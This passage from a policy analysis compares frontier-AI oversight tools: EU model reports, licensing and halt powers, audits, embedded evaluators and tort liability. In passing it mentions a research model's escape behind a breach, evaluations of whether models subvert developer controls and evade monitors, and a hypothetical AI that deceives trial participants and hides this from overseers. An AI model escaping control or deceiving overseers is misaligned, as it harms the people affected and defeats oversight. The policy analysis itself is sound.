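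The other document is a model report, which the provider sends to the Commission's AI Office. It describes the model and how it behaves, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and any reports by outside evaluators. It must also give the provider's reasons for going ahead:

- a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
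- an account of how the provider made the decision, including any input from outside evaluators

OpenAI's promise to document its justification for accepting the remaining risk follows this part of the code closely.

The model report comes nearer to a safety case than anything American law requires. A developer that had written the kind of safety case Buhl and colleagues sketch could put most of it into the report, since both contain a claim, evidence for it and limits on when it holds. The provider must also update the report, even after release, when it has reason to think the justification has weakened.

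The report required by the code still differs from a safety case in three ways. The provider sets its own standard of acceptable risk, although it has to explain that standard. The code does not require the provider to break its argument into smaller claims that a reviewer can test one by one, so a vague justification might pass. Most importantly, nobody has to accept the report. The provider must send it by the time the model goes on the market, though the AI Office can allow a company acting in good faith to send a shorter version then and the full one up to 15 business days later. The provider can therefore release the model without waiting for a reply, whereas an offshore operator in Britain generally needs inspectors to accept its safety case before work begins.

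Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. A panel of scientific advisers can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert. The Commission can then ask the provider to comply, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers to fix the problem during talks, the Commission may make that offer binding.

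The Commission can enforce these requests with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times California's limit for a single violation. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's regime is weakest while a model is still inside the company. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it probably doesn't cover a research model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The code requires providers to consider risk throughout a model's life, but the Commission's formal powers matter mainly once a model reaches customers.

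### Proposals to license frontier models

Licensing would require a developer to get approval before going ahead. In May 2023, Sam Altman recommended to a Senate committee that an agency license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation* that July. OpenAI has since argued against federal approval of releases.

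In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote a full model law called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, the act would have created a federal Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. It also included permits, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers.

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a requirement that falls between filing and approval. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. They would not have to pass, so a developer could in principle do badly on the tests and still release the model. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers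 would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The department would draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight.

In 2026, senior White House officials considered mandatory licensing on the FDA's model before the President chose a voluntary programme in June, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. Amodei's November proposal for an agency that could block training or release has revived the idea of licensing.

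Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written the agency's history, is a critic of the FDA comparison, which he and Carson Ezell examined in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under what they call approval regulation, a company must carry out experiments to get a government licence. Drug trials have accepted endpoints, such as five-year survival, that both the company and the agency can measure, but there is no agreed equivalent for frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the product is hard to define, since a model changes with each update and behaves differently inside other companies' software. Some of its harms are too uncertain to assign probabilities to.

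Neel Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), doubt that governments are equipped to run a licensing system. Officials have few agreed criteria and little technical skill to apply them, so the companies that know most would help write the criteria. Licensing could then protect established developers from newcomers while doing little for safety.

The FDA's history offers the best reply to the objection about endpoints. Congress required proof that drugs work in 1962, and the agency spent years afterwards working out what counted as a good trial. An AI regulator could likewise begin with a few narrow questions, such as whether a model gives untrained people substantial help with a biological weapon, and add others as tests improve. A safety case could cover the rest, because it lets the developer propose the evidence. But without an endpoint, the reviewer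 has to decide whether an unfamiliar argument is good enough, which takes more expertise than reading a trial result.

Supporters of licensing have a weaker answer on expertise. A regulator can hire outside specialists and require licences only for the few models above a capability threshold, as in the last row of the table, but it still needs staff who can tell when a specialist is wrong. Regulatory capture is a real danger, but developers already influence the voluntary standards that would apply if governments did not require licences. A public licensing decision with written reasons would at least give outsiders something to challenge.

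The objections are strongest against a licence to train, because the regulator could judge only forecasts and the developer's containment plans. A licence for release would be based on better evidence, but would not cover models still inside the developer.

### The suspension of two Anthropic models

The United States has already made something like a licensing decision without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order creating the voluntary programme, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, one of its most capable models. According to Bullock, this was in practice an order to withdraw the model from the public. Anthropic said the controls stopped access to two of its models, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports.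 The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Bullock calls this a "de facto licensing regime". He takes no position on whether the suspension was wise, which depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was. He objects that the government seemed to be taken by surprise, used powers that Congress never designed for AI and gave the company no due process. Anthropic had no set standard to meet and no hearing at which to argue that it had met one, and a developer can't write a useful safety case for a decision made that way.

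The episode also weakens the argument that the only alternative to licensing is freedom to release. If officials believe a model is dangerous enough, they will look for a way to stop it. Legislation mainly determines whether they must give reasons and how soon the company can respond.

### The FRONTIER Act's halt power

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The scale of harm is the same as in SB 53. The power would cover any developer, regardless of revenue, that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

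The word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of catastrophic harm. Read literally, only the risk has to be present or impending, so the harm itself could be years away. A court might read the definition more narrowly.

The process begins with a provisional order, which does not require a technical assessment. Before issuing it, the Secretary must warn the developer and let it fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The government therefore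 carries the burden of proof that a safety case places on the developer.

A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Violators face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

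An order can be limited to certain users or purposes, or apply only while the developer lacks a named safeguard. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. A developer can apply to the Secretary to have the order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. The developer would have to argue, with evidence, that the risk has passed, so an order could lead to a small safety case on one question.

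The order would also cover later versions of the model and new models that developers train largely on its outputs. It would bind only the developer, related companies, their successors and people who knowingly act with them, so an unaffiliated person who had already downloaded the model's published weights could keep running it. The EU's power to recall a model has the same practical limit.

### Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act

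In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The table compares the draft, as reported, with the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
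|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Size of the risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of the risk | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; escape from control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from control |
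| Outside warning | Verifiers of the very largest developers must refer an imminent risk within 72 hours | Registered evaluators must report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| Other federal bodies | May not restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk | May not suspend a model |

The ban on action by other agencies would matter to Anthropic, which the Pentagon cut off in February and the Commerce Department suspended in June. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have to approve any suspension like the one in June.

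The FRONTIER Act offers less protection. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds, so officials could suspend a model for 18 days and lift the order before a judge considered it. The Act bans other federal action only when that action rests substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could argue that the ban did not cover an export control justified by the need to keep a sensitive technology from foreigners.

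According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, Anthropic calls its proposals "sensible policies" that would let the government block or deter dangerous releases. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The News International points out that the bar is high and that the draft was written by a company it would regulate. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. Officials could still use the power, since both bills consider the risk of harm, but they would have to argue from what might have happened.

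The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law, so its consistency depends on whether the draft is strong. The FRONTIER Act's clause on state law goes beyond disclosure and would stop states from requiring frontier developers to get approval before releasing a model, if the requirement concerned catastrophic risk. The clause doesn't mention orders to halt a model, so a shutdown power like the one proposed in California might survive.

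Whether a judge or a minister should decide depends on which failure seems more likely. A judge better protects a company from an official with a grudge, and courts can act within hours in an emergency. But a judge has no technical staff, and the Commerce Department has to ask the court first. A Secretary can act faster but can also decline to act. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the current Secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Neither bill's published terms oblige the government to use the power.

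The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have worked on a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic later put the senators' agreement on hold.

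### Staff and expertise

A filing requirement needs fewer officials than an approval requirement or a power to halt models, but someone still has to read the reports and notice what is missing. The FRONTIER Act would improve the reports by making any loss of control of a model a reportable incident, with no need to show injury or a risk of catastrophe. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, takes this to mean that developers would have to report a model's escape from a test environment to officials within 72 hours. On that reading, the Hugging Face breach would have been reportable, though it probably was not under California's definition.

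The same essay finds the reporting system weak. A report would need little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The bill gives officials no power to demand documents or testimony, so they would depend on what the developer volunteered. Only the verifiers of about five firms would have to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary, although the power to halt a model covers every frontier developer. The new Under Secretary who would run the system would have no fixed term, and the bill provides no funding.

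An earlier draft of the legislation would have authorised $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. At $500,000 for each specialist, including overheads, that would pay for 200 people and leave nothing for the computing power to run tests. It might be enough to review ten models a year carefully, but it would not be enough to review every update from every developer.

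A waiting period requires the same experts as an approval process, and they must finish their review by a fixed deadline even if two companies file in the same week. An approval process lets officials take longer, but a shortage of experts then delays developers.

A power to halt models requires a smaller team, but the team must be able to work out within days what a model did and whether it could do it again. This work is closer to accident investigation than to licensing. The National Transportation Safety Board has investigated American aviation accidents since the 1960s, with a basis in statute, its own funding and the power to compel evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government modelled on it in 2022, had neither a basis in statute nor the power to compel evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board by memo in January 2025, while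 the board was investigating a Chinese hack of American telephone companies.

Bullock argues that Congress should start building this capacity before it knows which powers it will need, because an agency cannot acquire the expertise in days or even months. He thinks even a modest disclosure and auditing law would be worth passing partly for that reason. The June suspension supports his argument, since the officials who stopped two models had to improvise the legal basis and the procedure.

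## Certified management systems and independent verification

A government that lacks specialists can rely on others to check AI companies. A company can pay an auditor to certify how it manages its AI work, or it can let outside researchers test whether its models are safe. Process certification is an established business, but independent verification of frontier AI safety is so new that legislators and companies are still deciding who may do it, what verifiers may see and how much they may publish.

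### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. As a management-system standard, it covers how an organisation runs its processes for developing or using AI. It does not set a level of safety that a model must reach.

A company that wants a certificate first decides which products and teams its management system will cover. It then writes an AI policy, gives named people responsibility for it, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and chooses controls. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, testing and suppliers, and the company can omit some if it explains why. It must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

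ISO writes standards but leaves certification to other bodies, which normally audit a company in two stages. The auditors first read the company's documents to see whether its management system is ready, and then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow it. If they find a serious failure, such as a required risk assessment that nobody carried out, the company has to fix it before it gets the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year during that time.

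National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check the auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, sets extra requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. Accreditation is generally voluntary, so customers have to check whether a certificate's issuer is accredited.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had an accredited certificate from the American audit firm Schellman. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have certificates for some of their cloud and AI services, but a certificate for a cloud service may not cover the team that trains the company's next frontier model.

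### How a certified company could release an unsafe model

Suppose a certified developer requires every model to pass a test of whether it helps with biological weapons before a named manager signs the release. The company treats any score below 40 percent as safe. A new model scores 31 percent, so the manager signs and the company releases it. But the testers had asked the model one question at a time. When users connect it to laboratory software and let it work for hours, it gives them the help that the test was supposed to rule out.

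At the next annual audit, the auditor picks five releases and asks for the records. The file for this model contains a risk assessment, a score and a signature, all dated before the release, so the auditor finds nothing wrong. A good auditor might ask how the company arrived at 40 percent, but a management-systems auditor is unlikely to know whether the answer makes biological sense. The standard also leaves the choice of risk criteria to the company. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board made much the same complaint about American offshore safety programmes.

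The certificate still has some value to someone reviewing a safety case. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer relies on an evaluation report to show that its model is below a red line. The reviewer needs to know that the testers examined the released version, that nobody trained it further afterwards, and that the report includes all unfavourable runs. These facts are much easier to establish if the developer keeps reliable records and an auditor has sampled them.

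Clear responsibility also helps. In the chatbot incident of 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem long before anyone stopped the job. A working management system should specify in advance who can stop such a job and record when each person acted. A safety case could use those records as evidence about response times, but not as evidence that the monitor will detect what the next model does.

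### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (2026). The requirement, in SB 315, applies to large frontier developers, using the same revenue test as California. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

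The engrossed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly lets the developer choose its own auditor, but the auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the audit's result. The ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm, while for individual auditors the bill only requires the report to disclose any conflicts of interest.

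The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. Each developer writes its own framework, and therefore much of the standard that the auditor applies. The auditor can check a specific promise, such as a halt at a certain capability, but will have the same trouble with vague promises as the Attorney General. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority, so the audit partly resembles certification under ISO/IEC 42001.

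The audit has a large advantage over public disclosure because the auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, along with any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on company premises and take no notes. These rules protect secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it harder to defend a finding that the company disputes.

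Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the text lets the developer redact that version too. The developer therefore controls what the public and the state see, though it must explain its redactions in general terms, as in California.

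A bad audit report doesn't block a model, but it could help the Illinois Attorney General prove that a developer broke its own framework. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit provisions don't require an auditor who discovers a dangerous model to warn anyone outside the company, whereas Anthropic's AEGIS draft would require registered evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

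A developer could comply with the act by following a federal law that the state has designated, but the state can only designate a law that requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half from the act's passage to build the auditing expertise.

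### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws about verifiers. SB 813 creates an official status for expert bodies that assess AI risks, and AB 1405 sets rules for anyone who sells certain AI audits.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Under the enacted text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have staff with technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and work free of control by the companies they assess. It must also convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts, to help identify standards.

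The law does not require the agency to decide how much risk from a model is acceptable. Two state-designated bodies could therefore judge the same model by different tests and reach different answers. Each body must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and any changes in its governance, but need not report on the models it has assessed.

The bill's text rules out any duty for developers to use one of these bodies, and the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

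An early draft of SB 813, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured somebody or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. This safe harbour was limited, because a plaintiff could still have won with good evidence that the developer had not.

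The enacted law contains no safe harbour. In a suit over harm, the fact that an audit took place under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can show the audit to a jury, but the plaintiff can argue that the auditor examined the wrong things. The law also does not impose liability solely for failing to meet one of its standards.

A reasonable argument for the presumption was that companies rarely pay for scrutiny that brings them no benefit. The argument against it is that injured people would have borne the losses from verifiers' mistakes, and nobody knows how often verifiers make them. With the presumption gone, a developer might still want an audit to reassure customers or to use as evidence in court, but a company that expects a bad result can choose not to have one.

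From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone to register before offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California. The term covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. It probably does not cover a voluntary test of whether a model can help with a weapon.

Registering as an auditor is easy. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor supplies contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and the procedure it follows, including the standards it uses, which could be ISO standards. It must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, but few exist for the safety of frontier models. The state does not examine applicants and says that registration is not an endorsement.

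The conduct rules are more demanding. An auditor can't audit its own work, so a firm that designed a developer's monitoring system can't later certify it. No one who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit within the past 12 months can be assigned to the audit. The legislature weakened one rule. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in it.

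The auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access. This rule is useful because a clean result means little if the company withheld the relevant logs. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may verify | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | Bodies the state designates | Any registered auditor |
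| Against what | The act and the developer's own framework | Methods the verifier proposes | State law, using industry standards where they exist |
| Must developers take part? | Yes, if they are large | No | No, the law only regulates auditors |
| Who sees the result | The public, with redactions | The law does not say | The company |
| Legal effect | Can support a state enforcement action | Evidence in a suit over harm, but not conclusive | An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration |

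The California laws will probably matter more once another law requires audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step towards auditing requirements, and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### Evaluators inside the company

In 2026, several groups of researchers gained more access to AI companies by agreement than these laws would give them. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a developer for a time, with some access to its code, records and staff. Most of the arrangements have involved OpenAI, and the rules on what evaluators could publish varied.

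In February, METR began a pilot to examine the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This at least tells readers who can't see the evidence that the missing parts would not have changed the result. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post.

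From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI. CNA reported that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. Both groups expect more openness next time. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

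OpenAI signed four agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
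| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is still open |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with a further eight intended in early 2027; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

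Apollo's part is the closest to a safety case review. Its team will test four claims of the kind a reviewer would want checked one at a time: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The terms limit Apollo's assessment. OpenAI agrees in advance on the models, periods and questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). It may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo may suggest names.

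Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that METR and Redwood lacked in the summer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". If OpenAI removes evidence from a report, Apollo can say how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

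In September, Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi quotes the November terms at length, welcomes the agreements but says they fall far short of this. For example, the engagements are short and give no access to the company's internal chat. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in the newsletter, describes outside auditors bargaining with the company over small improvements in access after Altman's promise. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much for the team to answer its original questions (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)).

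OpenAI has reason to be cautious, because an outsider with an employee's access could carry valuable secrets to a competitor. CNA reports that AI companies worry about this. But if a verifier can examine only what the developer has agreed to show, a clean report is evidence only about that part of the company. A safety case that cited Apollo's findings would have to state those limits in its scope.

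### When the developer chooses and pays

The main objection to independent verification is that the developer usually picks and pays the verifier. A verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Legislators have tried to address this in several ways.

Illinois and California both ban payments that depend on the result, but verifiers still have a reason to please clients who might hire them again. Suppose a verifier charges a developer $2 million a year whatever its reports conclude, and a harsh report adds 40 percentage points to the chance that the developer will go elsewhere for the next five years. That report would reduce the verifier's expected revenue by $4 million, twice the annual fee.

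Revocable status is a stronger remedy, because a verifier that loses it loses every client. In the example, that would cost the verifier $50 million over five years, which would outweigh the gain from leniency if the state caught more than 8 percent of lenient audits. California can suspend or end a designation under SB 813, and it can remove an auditor from the AB 1405 registry after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem. Illinois's audit provisions create no such status. Lenient audits would be hard to catch because most, even of a dangerous model, would end without a disaster. Officials would have to repeat some audits themselves, which would require the specialists they lacked when they turned to verifiers. A state with only three or four competent verifiers may also hesitate to disqualify one.

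Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer goes furthest toward making audits independent, and there is good evidence for this from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories normally hired their own environmental auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that assignment alone would have been enough. Pollution is also much easier to measure a second time than a model's tendency to deceive.

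Neither Illinois nor California assigns verifiers. The European Commission comes closest because it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, either to judge compliance when the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. Under assignment, a state might send a less capable team than the developer would have hired, and the developer would have to open its systems to people it did not choose. A regulator could reduce both problems by drawing at random from a short list of qualified verifiers and letting the developer object to a particular one for a stated reason, such as the verifier's work for a competitor.

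Money is also only one source of pressure on verifiers. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI still had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was able to assess models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement because DeepSeek publishes the weights. For a closed model, a verifier needs the developer's permission to see anything. A state-appointed verifier would have to bargain for access to records and staff and for permission to publish, as Apollo did, unless it had a legal right to them.

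## Liability for harm

A court can order a developer to hand over records that a verifier would have to negotiate for, but usually only after someone has been harmed and sued. Tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation, affects what companies do long before that, because a developer that expects to pay for the damage its models cause has a reason to spend money on preventing it. This incentive does not depend on new AI legislation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American tort law already requires everyone, including frontier developers, to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property.

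### One worm and three kinds of liability

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and the worm does $500 million of damage to hospitals and small businesses. The criminal has no money, so the victims sue the developer. The kind of liability determines what they have to prove.

Under negligence, people harmed by an AI system must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their losses. One definition of reasonable care, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes is debated, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a filter costing $1 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a worm that causes $500 million in damage from 2 percent to 1 percent. The filter would prevent $5 million of expected damage a year, so a developer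 that left it out would be negligent under this definition.

The victims must also show that the misuse was foreseeable. AI companies' public warnings about this kind of misuse help them do so. The developer could reply that the criminal broke the chain of causation by deliberately jailbreaking the model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards). American states disagree about whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues think they could disagree about AI in the same way.

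Under strict liability, the victims would not have to show carelessness, and the developer would owe the $500 million even if it had the best safeguards in the industry. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. But courts rarely add to these activities, and they usually don't hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its control. The victims of the worm would probably lose a strict liability claim today, although their lawyers could argue that a model on the developer's own servers never left its control.

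Product liability covers harm from defective products. For design defects it has moved closer to negligence, although lawyers often call it strict. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), victims must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which here could be the same model with the filter. They would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product. Courts have mostly said that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object, but that may be changing. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that a New York trial court allowed product-liability and negligence claims over the design of an algorithm to proceed against ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The court did not decide whether the claims were right.

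### What a developer expects to pay

A simple formula gives the developer's expected bill for one kind of harm in a year:

expected payment = p × q × the smaller of D and A

Here p is the probability of the harm, q is the chance the victims can prove their case, D is the damage and A is the most the company can pay. The expected damage to society is p × D. The table compares the worm with a catastrophe, using invented figures for a company that can pay $50 billion.

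| | Worm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in a year | 2% | 0.2% |
| Damage | $500 million | $1 trillion |
| Chance that victims prove their case | 50% | 50% |
| Expected damage | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Developer's expected payment | $5 million | $50 million |
| Share of the damage the developer expects to pay | 50% | 2.5% |

Liability works fairly well in the worm case. Even under strict liability, where the developer still pays for harm from worms that get past the filter, the $1 million filter halves the developer's expected liability, saving it $2.5 million. The developer will therefore buy the filter even though victims win only half the time.

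Suppose, however, that a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve the risk of the catastrophe, preventing $1 billion of expected damage. Omitting it would plainly be negligent under the cost test. But adopting it would save the developer at most $50 million in expected liability, even if having it were a complete defense to every claim. A company that considered only its legal costs would go without the safeguard and accept a small chance of bankruptcy.

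Most of this shortfall comes from the limit on what the company can pay. Even if victims were certain to win, the developer would expect to pay only $100 million, or 5 percent of the expected damage. Making lawsuits easier to win therefore does little to prevent catastrophes. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for enormous losses because they think full liability would be unfair.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes collecting damages earlier, in near-miss cases. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that using such a system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would therefore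 award each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the compensation. Here the multiple would be 200. Weil thinks that state courts or legislatures could change both rules. He concedes that the 0.2 percent would be hard to estimate, but replies that regulators must make similar guesses before anything has failed. That is a fair reply, although a jury that overestimated the figure tenfold would raise the award to $20 billion.

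The proposal also depends on near misses happening. If the system had only a one in ten chance of causing a provable near miss, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly when near misses are unlikely.

### Liability as the main tool

Weil's best argument for relying on liability, which is also made for safety cases, is that no official has to know which safeguard works. Developers that pay for the harm they cause can compare the options themselves. Strict liability also gives them a reason to look for new safeguards, whereas negligence law mostly requires them to follow established practice. A jury rules after a failure has happened, so it can examine what went wrong.

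Liability may also be easier to enact than detailed rules. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that liability needs less political agreement, because companies pay for a disputed risk only if it materialises. Lobbyists may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency.

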